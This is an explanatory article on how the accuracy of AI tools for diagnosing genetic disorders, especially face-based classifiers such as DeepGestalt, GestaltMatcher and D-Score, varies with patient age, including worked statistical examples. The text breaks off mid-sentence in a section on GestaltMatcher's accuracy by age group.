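# How the accuracy of AI diagnosis of genetic disorders varies with the patient's age

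## Genetic disorders that change with age, and how diagnostic AI is scored

A genetic disorder is a condition caused by a change in a person's DNA. Researchers have found the causes of well over 6,000 such conditions, and many are so rare that a doctor may practise for decades without seeing a particular one. Duong and Solomon (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics*, note that no clinician can know them all and that there are too few specialists, which makes the field an obvious place to use diagnostic software. Such software now works from faces, heart tests, written descriptions and medical records. Its accuracy can depend on the patient's age, partly because many genetic disorders look different in an infant, a teenager and an older adult, and partly because doctors have described them far more fully in children.

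### One DNA change, different signs at different ages

In most of these disorders, the DNA change is present from conception. The phenotype, which is everything observable about the person (facial shape, symptoms, test results), can change with age as signs appear, fade or give way to others. The age of onset, when the first sign appears, ranges from before birth to old age across genetic disorders.

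Some of the delay comes from when genes switch on and off. Kingdom and Wright (2022), in *Incomplete Penetrance and Variable Expressivity*, give the example of *GRIN2B* and *GRIN2A*, which encode parts of the same receptor in brain cells. *GRIN2B* is active before birth, and damaging variants in it are associated with severe cognitive problems from birth. *GRIN2A* becomes active after birth, and its variants are associated with epilepsy in childhood and schizophrenia in adults. In other disorders, such as Huntington disease, symptoms start only after damage has built up. According to *Challenges in Clinicogenetic Correlations*, a faulty protein may accumulate slowly, or nerve cells may die one by one until too few remain.

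The effects of systemic primary carnitine deficiency depend more on the demands placed on the body. Carnitine carries long-chain fatty acids into the mitochondria, where cells burn them for energy. People with this disorder have two faulty copies of the gene for the carnitine transporter, so they lose carnitine in their urine and their cells hold too little of it. A child who goes without food normally burns fat. Without enough carnitine, the child's body uses up its glucose instead, blood sugar drops, and unburned fat collects in the liver, muscles and heart. Magoulas and El-Hattab (2012) report in *Systemic primary carnitine deficiency* that about half of the known patients fell ill at around the age of two with episodes of low blood sugar, which fasting or a common cold could set off. The other half typically fell ill at around four, with weak muscles and an enlarged, weakened heart.

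The symptoms are less clear in adults. *Assessing large language model performance related to aging in genetic conditions* (Othman, Flaharty and colleagues, 2025) describes adults with the deficiency as more prone to disturbed heart rhythm and sudden cardiac death. Magoulas and El-Hattab knew of only a few adults with rhythm problems. Most of the adults they describe tired easily or had no symptoms, and some women learned they had the condition only after newborn screening found low carnitine in their babies. The more recent *Primary Carnitine Deficiency* entry in GeneReviews, an online reference work for clinicians, also says that adults may tire easily or have no symptoms, and adds that pregnancy can make a rhythm problem worse. A diagnostic tool that relies on symptoms therefore has many to use in a two-year-old with this disorder, but may have none in the child's mother.

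Rubinstein-Taybi syndrome causes broad thumbs, distinctive facial features and, usually, intellectual disability. Othman and colleagues, who sorted 282 conditions by age pattern, use it as their example of a disorder whose presentation changes as the patient ages, from growth failure in childhood to obesity in adulthood. The change is gradual, since weight gain can begin in childhood or adolescence and adults tend to stay short.

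Patients with Pompe disease (acid maltase deficiency) lack an enzyme that breaks down glycogen, the body's stored sugar, and the glycogen that remains damages muscle. Each patient has one of two forms. GeneReviews' *Pompe Disease* uses "infantile-onset" only for patients who have heart muscle disease before 12 months of age. Without treatment, these infants commonly die within two years. The late-onset form can start at any time from the first decade of life to the seventh, with weakness mainly in the hips and thighs and, often, trouble breathing. An infant with a grossly thickened heart and a 50-year-old who struggles with stairs can therefore have the same disease, and the same DNA or enzyme test confirms the diagnosis in both.

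### Penetrance is a figure with an age attached

Some people who carry a disease-causing variant never fall ill. Penetrance is the share of carriers who show the expected signs, and Kingdom and Wright argue that the number means almost nothing unless someone states an age. If T is the age at which a carrier first shows signs, age-dependent penetrance is

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the share of carriers who show signs by age t. The curve can only rise, and it levels off below 100% if some carriers stay well for life. *Toward robust clinical genome interpretation*, a proposal for standard terms in the field, fixes the endpoint at a lifespan of 80 years.

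The share of carriers who develop a genetic disorder can rise steeply late in life. For one *LRRK2* variant that causes Parkinson's disease in carriers without Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, *Challenges in Clinicogenetic Correlations* gives estimates of about 7% at age 60, 29% at 70 and 43% at 80. The share can also rise through most of adult life. Facioscapulohumeral muscular dystrophy weakens the muscles of the face, shoulders and upper arms, and its severity depends on the number of copies a person has of a certain DNA segment. In *Low penetrance in facioscapulohumeral muscular dystrophy type 1*, the estimated risk of muscle weakness for carriers of six to eight copies was 35% by age 20, 60% by 40 and 81% by 60. For carriers of nine or ten copies, it was 19%, 44% and 71%. *Where genotype is not predictive of phenotype* lists *MYBPC3*, one of the genes involved in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy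 (a thickening of the heart muscle), among many genes with age-dependent penetrance.

These figures depend on who was in the study. The muscular dystrophy curves are based on 65 patients whose own illness had led to the diagnosis and only 25 unaffected carriers, so the 35% at age 20 has a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 49%. Including the patients also raises the estimate. Penetrance was 79% among all 124 carriers in the study and 57% when the 65 patients were excluded. Kingdom and Wright write that, across genetics, studies that start from clinics find higher penetrance and earlier onset than studies of volunteers from the general population, and that the truth probably lies in between.

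### Why most published cases are children

An AI tool learns from whatever cases doctors have recorded, and for genetic disorders those are mostly paediatric. Othman and colleagues put this down first to the doctors. Most clinical geneticists who diagnose and manage these patients also trained in paediatrics, so they see children and write about children. A 2019 survey gives some idea of the result in daily practice: Jenkins, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *The 2019 US medical genetics workforce*, found that 86% of 491 practising US clinical geneticists spent at least some of their time on paediatric genetics. (Only about 40% of those invited replied.)

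Until recent decades, many people with severe genetic disorders died before adulthood, so for some conditions doctors had few adults to describe. Better supportive care and new treatments now help more patients reach adulthood, but descriptions of these disorders in adults have not kept up.

The remaining cause is money, at least in the United States. *The Diagnostic Landscape of Adult Neurogenetic Disorders* reports that US insurers accept the medical need for exome and genome sequencing (tests that read all the protein-coding DNA, or nearly all the DNA) mainly in children, and that most adults are not covered. Recent expansions have also mainly benefited children. *Advancing access to genome sequencing for rare genetic disorders* (Jobanputra, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors work for the sequencing company Illumina, reports that when the largest US commercial insurer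 widened its genome sequencing policy in 2023, the new cover was for children. MultiState (2025), a US policy firm, counted 17 state Medicaid programmes (public insurance for people on low incomes) that paid for rapid genome sequencing in critically ill infants. Four of them had extended it to patients under 21 in paediatric intensive care.

*Practice-Based Insights into Adult Genetics*, which covers more than 7,000 patients at one large adult genetics clinic, found that the share of tests that gave a diagnosis fell as patients got older, but exome or genome sequencing still gave one in over 30% of cases in every age group. A low rate of diagnosis in adults therefore doesn't seem to explain why insurers hold back. Doctors had already chosen to refer these patients, so the figure does not apply to adults in general. Still, it suggests that many adults have an undiagnosed genetic disorder,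 and these adults cannot appear in a training set.

Developers' tests of their tools have the same bias. Duong, Hu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Neural Networks for Classification and Image Generation of Aging in Genetic Syndromes* that researchers had validated face-based diagnosis primarily on children, and that nobody knew whether it worked across the lifespan.

### What the tools do and how researchers score them

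Facial analysis tools compare a photograph of the patient with patterns learned from people with known syndromes, and either suggest diagnoses or score how unusual the face is. These tools dominated the early work. Duong and Solomon cite a review in which 58 of 134 articles on deep learning in clinical genetics used a single product, Face2Gene. Heart-signal tools analyze electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) or ultrasound images of the heart for signs of disease. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text in response to a written description of the patient. Screening tools search electronic health records for people whose codes, test results and notes resemble those of patients with a known disorder.

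To score a diagnostic AI, researchers need a reference standard, the test or judgement they take as the true diagnosis. For age-dependent disorders, the choice of standard changes who counts as affected and who counts as a control, meaning a person without the disorder. By the *LRRK2* estimates above, about 93 of 100 carriers have no Parkinson's disease at 60. All 100 count as affected if the standard is a DNA test, but those 93 count as controls if it is a neurologist's examination, including about 35 who will have the disease by 80.

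Suppose the standard is settled and a tool examines 100 patients, 50 children and 50 adults. Ten people in each group have the disorder.

| | Affected, flagged | Affected, missed | Unaffected, flagged | Unaffected, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 children | 9 | 1 | 6 | 34 |
| 50 adults | 5 | 5 | 2 | 38 |
| All 100 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 72 |

Sensitivity is the share of affected people whom the tool flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disorder, here 14 of 22, or 64%.

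The tool is right about 86 of the 100 patients, and it is right about 43 of the 50 children and 43 of the 50 adults, so by plain accuracy age makes no difference whatever. But the mistakes are of opposite kinds. In children the tool finds 90% of the affected and raises six false alarms. In adults it raises only two and misses half of the people it is meant to find. The overall sensitivity of 70% describes neither group. (With ten affected people in each, the gap itself is shaky: the 95% intervals run from about 60% to 98% for the children and from 24% to 76% for the adults.)

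PPV also depends heavily on how common the disorder is. Suppose the same tool, still with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity in children, screens 100,000 children, of whom 100 are affected. It flags 90 of the affected children and 14,985 healthy ones, so the PPV drops from 60% to 0.6%. If a disorder is more common in one age group than another, the tool's PPV will differ between them even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

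A diagnostic tool usually flags a patient when the patient's score is above a threshold. Reducing the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. To compare tools without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the probability that a tool scores a random affected person above a random unaffected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A tool can have the same AUC in two age groups even when a shared threshold works poorly for one of them. For example, if every adult, affected or not, scores ten points lower than a comparable child, the tool ranks adults as well as it ranks children, but a threshold suited to children will miss many affected adults.

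Pooling the ages causes a different problem, because the pooled AUC then depends partly on how the tool ranks people of different ages against each other, which doctors rarely want to know. The 100 patients above form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one affected and one unaffected person, and 800 of those pairs contain a child and an adult, so these comparisons make up half of the pooled AUC. If a disorder is more common in one age group, a tool can raise its pooled AUC just by giving everyone in that group a higher score.

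When a tool states a probability, its calibration matters, meaning how closely the stated probability agrees with how often the disorder is present. Suppose a tool gives 100 children and 100 adults each a 30% chance of having a disorder, and 40 of the children and 20 of the adults have it. Overall, 60 of the 200 patients have the disorder, exactly 30%, so the tool looks perfectly calibrated even though it underestimates the probability for children and overestimates it for adults.

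Tools that offer a ranked list of diagnoses need another measure, top-k accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k suggestions. A correct diagnosis ranked third counts towards top-5 accuracy but not top-1. The overall score depends on the mix of ages in the test set, so it can hide poor accuracy in one age group. If the test set has two children for every adult, a tool with 95% top-10 accuracy in children and 50% in adults scores 80% overall.

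## Recognising Williams syndrome and 22q11.2 deletion from faces at five ages

Duong and colleagues at the US National Human Genome Research Institute had noticed that nobody knew whether face-based diagnosis worked outside childhood, and they designed their 2022 study to find out. Other facial analysis tools cover hundreds of syndromes, but the group chose only two so that it could find enough faces at every age. The result is preliminary, since it comes from a small set of photographs and a type of neural network that dates from 2019.

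### The two syndromes

Williams syndrome affects about one in 7,500 newborns. According to MedlinePlus' *Williams syndrome*, a US government page for the public, people with it have mild to moderate intellectual disability or learning problems, heart and blood vessel problems, distinctive facial features, and an outgoing personality with an extreme interest in other people.

People with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, which some doctors call DiGeorge syndrome, lack a small piece of chromosome 22. It affects about one newborn in 4,000 to 7,000 and can cause heart, immune and hormone problems that need immediate attention. Its facial features are less distinctive than those of Williams syndrome, and Duong and colleagues think this is one reason doctors miss the condition. They chose these two syndromes partly because of this difference.

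### Training one classifier on all ages

The group searched Google and PubMed, a database of medical papers, for photographs of people with either syndrome or with other genetic conditions that resemble them. It collected 1,894 images and sorted them into infants (under 2), children (2 to 9), adolescents (10 to 19), young adults (20 to 34) and older adults (35 and over). It set aside 181 images for testing, with 50 of each syndrome (ten per age group) and 81 of the other conditions. The diagnosis that came with each picture was the reference standard.

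The classifier was EfficientNet-B4, a network already trained on a large photo collection to recognise everyday objects. The group trained it further to label each face as Williams syndrome, 22q11.2 deletion, another genetic condition, or unaffected. The unaffected faces came from FairFace, a public collection balanced by race, which supplied 51,740 training images alongside the group's own 1,713. Because it had so few affected faces, the group trained the classifier on all ages together, assuming that at least some features of a syndrome last through life.

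The group trained five networks, each on a different four-fifths of the training images. For each test face, it averaged the networks' probabilities, leaving out any network whose highest probability was below 0.5.

The classifier recognised 100% of the unaffected test faces, but this figure may be inflated. All the unaffected faces, and none of the affected ones, came from FairFace, so the network could have separated them partly by the style of the picture. The comparisons between genetic conditions are more informative, because the researchers gathered all of those images in the same way.

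### The classifier against clinical geneticists

The group emailed 225 clinical geneticists, of whom 34 completed a survey on Williams syndrome and 36 completed one on 22q11.2 deletion. After removing duplicates of the same survey version, the group analysed 30 surveys for each syndrome. Each geneticist saw 25 affected faces and 25 controls with similar-looking conditions, spread evenly over the five age groups, and chose between the name of the syndrome and "Other Condition" for each face. To give the classifier the same two choices, the group compared only its probabilities for those labels and took the label with the higher probability.

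On 22q11.2 deletion, the geneticists were right 59.3% of the time and the classifier 82%. On Williams syndrome, the geneticists were right 77.5% of the time and the classifier 93%. Random guessing would be right half the time. The geneticists had only a photograph, with no medical history or examination, so these scores understate what they can do in a clinic.

Those totals mix affected people with controls. The affected faces alone give the sensitivity at each age:

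| Age | 22q11.2 deletion: classifier | 22q11.2 deletion: geneticists | Williams: classifier | Williams: geneticists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 7 of 10 | 54.0% | 10 of 10 | 67.3% |
| 2 to 9 | 8 of 10 | 52.7% | 10 of 10 | 70.7% |
| 10 to 19 | 7 of 10 | 67.3% | 9 of 10 | 80.7% |
| 20 to 34 | 8 of 10 | 61.3% | 10 of 10 | 74.0% |
| 35 and over | 5 of 10 | 50.7% | 9 of 10 | 71.3% |

(A misprint hides the classifier's Williams score for adolescents in the published table, but only 9 of 10 fits the overall figure of 93%.)

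The classifier missed two of the 50 faces with Williams syndrome, too few to show much difference between ages. For 22q11.2 deletion, it recognised 70% to 80% of affected faces up to age 34, and 50% at older ages.

Duong and colleagues write that their classifier beat the geneticists in every age group. This is true for both syndromes when accuracy is averaged over affected faces and controls, but not when only affected faces are counted. In older adults with 22q11.2 deletion, the two were roughly tied, with the classifier identifying 50% of affected faces and the geneticists 50.7%. Duong and colleagues make an exception for this group in a table caption. The classifier did much better with controls of that age, correctly rejecting nine of ten, while the geneticists rejected 59.3%. This brought its average to 70%, compared with 55% for the geneticists.

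In older adults, the classifier had a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 50%. It correctly rejected most patients who had some other condition, but it also missed half of those who had 22q11.2 deletion. The high specificity does not help an older patient whose deletion has gone undiagnosed for decades.

### How much ten faces can show

Each figure for the classifier in the table rests on ten photographs. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true sensitivities that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For ten hits out of ten, the lower end is the sensitivity p at which a perfect score would happen only 2.5% of the time:

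p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.69.

The interval therefore runs from about 69% to 100%, so a classifier that gets all ten faces right could still miss three patients in ten. For five hits out of ten, the interval runs from about 19%, the sensitivity at which five or more hits would happen 2.5% of the time, to about 81%, the sensitivity at which five or fewer would. The interval for eight out of ten, the score in children and young adults with 22q11.2 deletion, is about 44% to 97%, which overlaps widely with the interval for five.

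Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, also shows no clear difference between eight out of ten and the older adults' five out of ten (p = 0.35). Pooling the four younger groups, where the classifier found 30 of 40, and comparing them with the older adults still gives a p-value of 0.14. Chance could easily produce a drop of this size, but the data are also compatible with a very large drop, and ten faces are too few to distinguish between the two.

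The AI's advantage over the geneticists is also less certain at any one age than it is overall. When the researchers compared the two on faces of people with 22q11.2 deletion at each age, only the difference for children was significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.04). The p-value was 0.18 for infants and 0.44 for adolescents.

Fifteen geneticists judged each image, so each of their percentages comes from 150 answers, but about only ten faces. If the ten older adults had unusually mild features, all fifteen geneticists would have done badly on them. The researchers had planned the size of the study around the number of geneticists, estimating that 30 would give a 95% chance of detecting a 10% difference. They made no such calculation for the number of faces at each age, although comparisons between ages depend on it.

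The geneticists were poor judges of which ages they struggled with for Williams syndrome. Half said older adults were hard to recognise and almost half said the same of infants, yet they recognised 71.3% of the older adults, compared with 70.7% of the children. For 22q11.2 deletion, 60% said infants were difficult and 40% said older adults were. They did do poorly with both groups, and slightly worse with older adults. The geneticists were most accurate with adolescents for both syndromes, although Duong and colleagues had expected them to do best with young patients, whom they see most often.

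### Which parts of the face mattered

The group made occlusion maps to find out whether the classifier used different features at different ages. They hid a 20-by-20-pixel square of a photograph and recorded how the probability of the correct label changed, then moved the square ten pixels and repeated this until they had covered the whole image. If hiding the bridge of the nose lowered the probability, the classifier was relying on that area. They then averaged the maps of the ten test faces for each syndrome at each age to make one composite.

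In 22q11.2 deletion, the area around the eyes, the bridge of the nose and the lower jaw seemed to matter at all ages. An area above the side of the jaw stood out in the youngest group, while the eye region and the root of the nose mattered more in older people. In Williams syndrome, the eyes and mouth mattered at all ages, and the root of the nose became less useful with age. These descriptions come from inspecting maps by eye, and Duong and colleagues caution that researchers have not fully validated such maps for medical images.

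They also tried to measure the differences with a permutation test. To compare infants with children, for example, they took the ten maps from each group, shuffled all 20 into two random sets of ten, and averaged each set. A separate network turned each average map into a list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists measured how different the maps were. They repeated the shuffle 100 times. If age affects the maps, the distance between the real age groups should be larger than nearly all of the shuffled distances.

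The paper reports significant differences among the five age groups, but its example does not support this. For infants and children with 22q11.2 deletion, the real distance between the maps was larger than 43 of the 100 shuffled distances. The other 57 were at least as large as the real one, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.57. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the real distance would have to exceed about 95 of them. The example counts as significant only if the threshold is set at exceeding five of the 100, and two groups with no real difference would meet that threshold about 95% of the time.

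The largest distances involved infants and older adults, and the maps varied more with age in Williams syndrome than in 22q11.2 deletion. Both findings are plausible, since the faces of infants and older adults should differ most. But the evidence that the classifier relies on different features at different ages is weaker than the paper suggests.

### Smiles as a confounder

Facial expression, as well as age, might explain differences between the maps. Duong and colleagues suspected that it made the adolescents with Williams syndrome stand out. People with the syndrome have a reputation for friendliness, and 60% of the Williams test images showed a full or partial smile, compared with 44% of the images of other conditions.

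The geneticists recognised 82.4% of the smiling faces with Williams syndrome and 58.3% of the unsmiling ones. This gap of 24 points is much larger than the 13.4 points between their best and worst age groups for the syndrome, adolescents and infants. If the ten adolescents included five or six more smiling faces than the ten infants did, that alone would explain the difference between the two groups. With so few photographs, an effect of expression can therefore be mistaken for an effect of age.

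However, the smiling and unsmiling faces belonged to different people, and those who smiled may simply have had clearer features of the syndrome. Two years later, the same group addressed this problem in *Approximating facial expression effects on diagnostic accuracy via generative AI* (Patel, Othman and colleagues, 2024). They used software to change the expression on a face while keeping the person and the syndrome the same. The geneticists' accuracy fell from 65.6% to 52.7% when the smile was removed from eight faces with Williams syndrome, and from 60.7% to 50% when a smile was added to eight faces with 22q11.2 deletion.

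The evidence on whether smiling affects software's accuracy is mixed. Patel and colleagues trained a different classifier, which recognised 92.3% of smiling and 83.3% of unsmiling people with Williams syndrome across 523 photographs. Yet editing the smile out of the eight test faces hardly changed its output. Those faces may have been too easy to classify, because the classifier gave the right label an average probability of 98% with or without the smile. All the edited faces belonged to people aged 2 to 20, and the study did not break its results down by age, so it does not show whether a smile matters as much in a baby or a 50-year-old.

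### Making the same synthetic face older

Duong and colleagues also tried to make up for the lack of photographs by creating artificial ones with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture of a face, and the second network learns to distinguish generated faces from real ones. As the second network improves, the generator has to produce more convincing faces.

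Their generator took three inputs: a list of random numbers r that determined the individual's appearance, a code d for the condition, and a code a for the age group. The standard design uses a single code for each label, so older adults with 22q11.2 deletion would have needed their own code, learned from a few dozen photographs. The group split the label into condition and age, so the generator could learn the code for older adults from everyone over 35, including unaffected people, and the code for 22q11.2 deletion from patients of all ages.

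To show one synthetic person at five ages, the group kept r and d fixed and moved the age code in equal steps from infant to older adult:

a(λ) = (1 − λ) · a(infant) + λ · a(older adult), with λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

The three middle faces are therefore blends of the youngest and oldest. The group did not use the codes that the generator had learned for children, adolescents and young adults, and the facial features of a syndrome may not change with age the way these blends do.

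The group then retrained the classifier on the real faces plus an equal number of synthetic affected faces, spread evenly across the ages so that age groups with few real faces gained the most. Accuracy rose from 68% to 76% for 22q11.2 deletion and from 94% to 100% for Williams syndrome, but fell from 86.4% to 82.7% for other genetic conditions. It stayed at 100% for unaffected faces, so the average over the four labels rose from 87.1% to 89.7%. (The paper gives 90.35%, which does not match its four figures.) The retrained classifier got seven more people with the two syndromes right and three more people with other conditions wrong, a net gain of four among 181 test images.

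Duong and colleagues suspect that the ageing sequences helped because they showed the classifier how a syndrome develops in one person, but their other experiments make this hard to confirm. They also trained on synthetic faces that blended two conditions, without ageing sequences, and the version with a 75–25 blend got the same total of 155 out of 181 right. Unrelated synthetic faces also raised the accuracy for 22q11.2 deletion to 76%, so any extra variety in the training set may have been enough.

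### Why the oldest group with 22q11.2 deletion did not improve

With the ageing sequences, the classifier found one more person with 22q11.2 deletion in each of the four younger groups, bringing the totals to 8, 9, 8 and 9 out of 10. In older adults, the total stayed at 5.

The most obvious possible explanation is the shortage of real photographs. The group had found only 35 images of people over the age of 35 with 22q11.2 deletion. If that number includes the ten test images, the classifier had 25 to learn from. Synthetic faces cannot add much, because the generator learned from the same few pictures. It could learn how faces age from photographs of other people, but that would help the classifier little if the deletion changes older faces in its own way. The group had seen a related problem in early trials, where too many unaffected faces in the training set made the synthetic patients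 look unaffected too.

A shortage of images can't be the whole explanation. The group had just 39 images of people over 35 with Williams syndrome, yet the classifier recognised nine of ten older adults with the syndrome without using synthetic faces, and all ten when using them. A few dozen photographs seem to be enough when the face is distinctive. The geneticists, who had learned from other patients and textbooks, did no better than guessing on the older adults with 22q11.2 deletion, which also suggests that these faces offer few clues. Duong and colleagues suggest that the features of Williams syndrome may become more obvious with age, while those of the deletion may not.

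The age group may be part of the problem, since it puts people of 36 together with people of 70. The ten test faces may also have been hard to classify. Separating these explanations would take many more photographs of older adults, preferably several of each person taken over the years.

The group later studied synthetic faces as a teaching aid, a use the 2022 paper had proposed especially for infants and older people. In *Recognition of Genetic Conditions After Learning With Images* (2024), Waikel, Othman and colleagues found that synthetic faces helped trainee paediatricians recognise two other conditions, Kabuki and Noonan syndromes, more than written descriptions did but less than real photographs. *GestaltGAN*, a 2025 paper on synthetic portraits of people with rare disorders, also proposes using them for teaching and to enlarge training sets, partly because they could ease concerns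 about patients' privacy.

The shortage of real images has continued. In an essay in *Perspectives on the Current and Future State of Artificial Intelligence* (Solomon, Cheatham and colleagues, 2025), Duong again discussed the small and uneven datasets that come with rare conditions. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a 2026 review, describes projects such as FaceMatch as promising. These projects follow patients' faces over time and could give software better information about faces at each age. The review adds that researchers still need to test such tools on new patients from diverse populations before assuming that the results apply more widely.

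## General facial analysis tools: DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher and D-Score

Clinics use more general tools than the two-syndrome classifier. Three of them, DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher and D-Score, are part of Face2Gene, a product of the US company FDNA. The largest comparison of these tools covers how their scores vary with age in much more detail than how often they are right at each age.

### How each tool analyses a face

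DeepGestalt is a neural network trained on more than 17,000 portraits covering over 200 syndromes. Given a new photograph, it scores how closely the face resembles each syndrome and lists the 30 with the highest scores. It cannot suggest a syndrome that was missing from its training set, and the rarest syndromes are left out because each one needs a minimum number of photographs to be included.

GestaltMatcher gets around this limit by comparing patients with each other. Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues (2024), in *GestaltMatcher Database*, describe an academic version that researchers in Bonn maintain. They first train a network to classify the better-documented syndromes, then remove its final layer, the one that makes the classification. The rest of the network turns each photograph into a list of 512 numbers, which work like coordinates in a space. The distance between two faces with coordinates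 u and v is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The tool measures the distance from the new face to every photograph in a gallery of diagnosed patients, and ranks the disorders by their closest photograph. One photograph is enough to put a disorder on the list. But if the only patients in the gallery with a certain disorder are toddlers, an adult with that disorder has to look more like one of those toddlers than like anyone with a different disorder.

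D-Score gives one number for how unusual a face looks, without naming a syndrome. The number is close to 0 for most unaffected people and close to 1 for most patients. Pantel, Hajjir and colleagues (2020) described its forerunner in *Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)*. They trained a support vector machine, a method that looks for the best boundary between two groups, to separate patients from unaffected people using the 30 scores that DeepGestalt gave each photograph. DeepGestalt's highest score alone had separated them with an AUC of 0.72. Using all 30 scores raised this to 0.89, because the particular set of syndromes that DeepGestalt suggests also helps to distinguish patients from unaffected people. D-Score applies the same idea with more data and a more complex model, and Face2Gene offers it to paediatricians deciding whether a child should see a geneticist.

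### The Charité comparison

*Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)* (Reiter, Pantel and colleagues, 2024) tested all three tools at the Charité, a university hospital in Berlin. It used 4,796 photographs that none of the tools had been trained on. Of these, 4,473 showed patients, covering 486 syndromes, and 323 showed unaffected controls. (The abstract describes all 4,796 as patients, but the paper's breakdown includes the controls in that total.) The reference standard was a diagnosis by a doctor or a genetic test.

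DeepGestalt put the right syndrome first in 56% of cases and among its 30 suggestions in 88%. The figures for GestaltMatcher were 43% and 76%, but it suggested 1,128 different syndromes during the test, compared with 340 for DeepGestalt. These percentages are averages over syndromes with at least five photographs, with each syndrome weighted equally.

Neither DeepGestalt nor GestaltMatcher can classify a person as having no syndrome. Both listed Angelman syndrome, which has rather mild facial features, among their 30 suggestions for more than 80% of the controls. When each tool's highest score was used to distinguish patients from controls, DeepGestalt had an AUC of 0.73 and GestaltMatcher had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. D-Score, which FDNA designed for this task, had an AUC of 0.86.

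Reiter and colleagues sorted the photographs with a known age into six groups: 0 to 2, 3 to 10, 11 to 20, 21 to 40, 41 to 60, and over 60 years. The scores DeepGestalt and GestaltMatcher gave their first suggestion were similar across all six groups, for both patients and controls.

This is weaker evidence of equal accuracy than it may seem, because the score measures how strongly a face resembles a syndrome, and a tool can give the wrong syndrome a high score. GestaltMatcher's median score was 0.42 for controls and between 0.39 and 0.43 for the three sets of patients, so it hardly depended on whether the person had a syndrome. Such a score is unlikely to reveal a difference between ages. Reiter and colleagues did not report how often either tool named the right syndrome in each age group.

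### D-Score rises with age

D-Score, by contrast, tended to give higher scores with age, especially in controls, so healthy older people scored as more "syndromic" than healthy children. Reiter and colleagues suspect that FDNA trained the tool mainly on children and that it scores signs of ageing as signs of a syndrome. They advise caution when using it on anyone over 21.

A later study supports the first part of this explanation. Pascolini, Didona and Tarani (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to the Craniofacial Recapitulation of Crisponi/Cold-Induced Sweating Syndrome*, write that D-Score was trained on photographs of children with and without a genetic disease and is meant only for paediatric patients. In the version they used, 2.6.0, a score above 0.75 indicates unusual features. Reiter and colleagues tested an early beta version and set no threshold, so their study gives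 no false positive rate for any age group.

The rise may also have affected patients more than it appears, because their scores had little room to increase. The median score was already between 0.96 and 0.99 in patients, compared with about 0.07 in controls.

Despite this trend, D-Score's AUC was 0.87 in people under 21 and 0.86 overall, which Reiter and colleagues describe as not markedly different. But the overall figure includes the people under 21, so this does not compare young people with adults. The paper's text gives no AUC for adults alone, although it should be possible to calculate one from the data the group released with it.

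The overall figure could hide a large difference. Suppose that adults made up 20% of the patients and 20% of the controls. Then only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the pairs of one patient and one control would consist of two adults. If the AUC were 0.62 among these pairs and 0.87 among all the others, the total would be

0.96 × 0.87 + 0.04 × 0.62 = 0.86.

The choice of controls adds to the uncertainty. Pantel and colleagues had matched each of the 323 controls to one of 323 patients by age, sex and ethnicity, but the other 4,150 patients in the comparison had no matched controls. If those patients were older or younger on average than the controls, part of the overall AUC reflects the age difference. Each age group also had few controls. An even split across the six groups would put about 54 in each, and there were probably fewer at the oldest ages.

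### How equal AUCs can hide unequal errors

Even if D-Score had the same AUC in adults as in children, it could still produce more false positives or more false negatives in adults. As an invented example, suppose a tool's scores in children are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for controls and 1.5 for affected children. The tool flags anyone who scores above 1.

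A control has to score more than one standard deviation above the average to be flagged, which happens 16% of the time. An affected child only has to score more than half a standard deviation below the average for affected children, which happens 69% of the time. For the AUC, take a random affected child and a random control. The difference between their scores has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √2, so it is above zero with a probability of

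Φ(1.5 / √2) = 0.86,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Now suppose that ageing adds 0.5 to every adult's score, affected or not. The order of the adults' scores does not change, so the AUC is still 0.86. But the threshold is still 1, so the tool now flags 31% of the controls and 84% of the affected adults.

| | Children | Adults, if all scores rise by 0.5 | Adults, if only controls' scores rise by 0.5 |
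|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, controls | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average score, affected | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 84% | 69% |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The tool would wrongly flag 309 of 1,000 unaffected adults, compared with 159 of 1,000 unaffected children, but it would miss a smaller share of affected adults than of affected children. The two-syndrome classifier had the opposite problem in older adults with 22q11.2 deletion, raising few false alarms but missing half the patients. A threshold of 1.5 for adults would give them the same error rates as children, though whether thresholds should differ by age is partly a question of fairness.

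The last column shows a worse case, in which ageing makes unaffected people look more unusual but leaves patients' scores unchanged. Adults then get twice as many false alarms as children without any gain in sensitivity, and the AUC falls to 0.76.

Either problem would barely change the overall AUC. If every adult's score rises by 0.5 and the test set is half children and half adults, the pooled AUC is 0.85. It is also 0.85 if only the adult controls' scores rise and a tenth of the controls are adults. Both results are 0.01 below the children's figure, the same gap that Reiter and colleagues found between people under 21 and everyone. The D-Score could therefore rank adults as accurately as children, or much less accurately, and still be compatible with their result. Either way, a single threshold will probably raise more false alarms in adults, because adult controls score higher.

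### GestaltMatcher's accuracy by age group

Lesmann and colleagues provide what the Charité comparison lacks, the share of correct answers at different ages. Their database held 10,980 portraits of 8,346 patients with 581 disorders in April 2024, and most of the patients were under 10. The group tested the academic version of GestaltMatcher on 882 photographs that it had not trained on:

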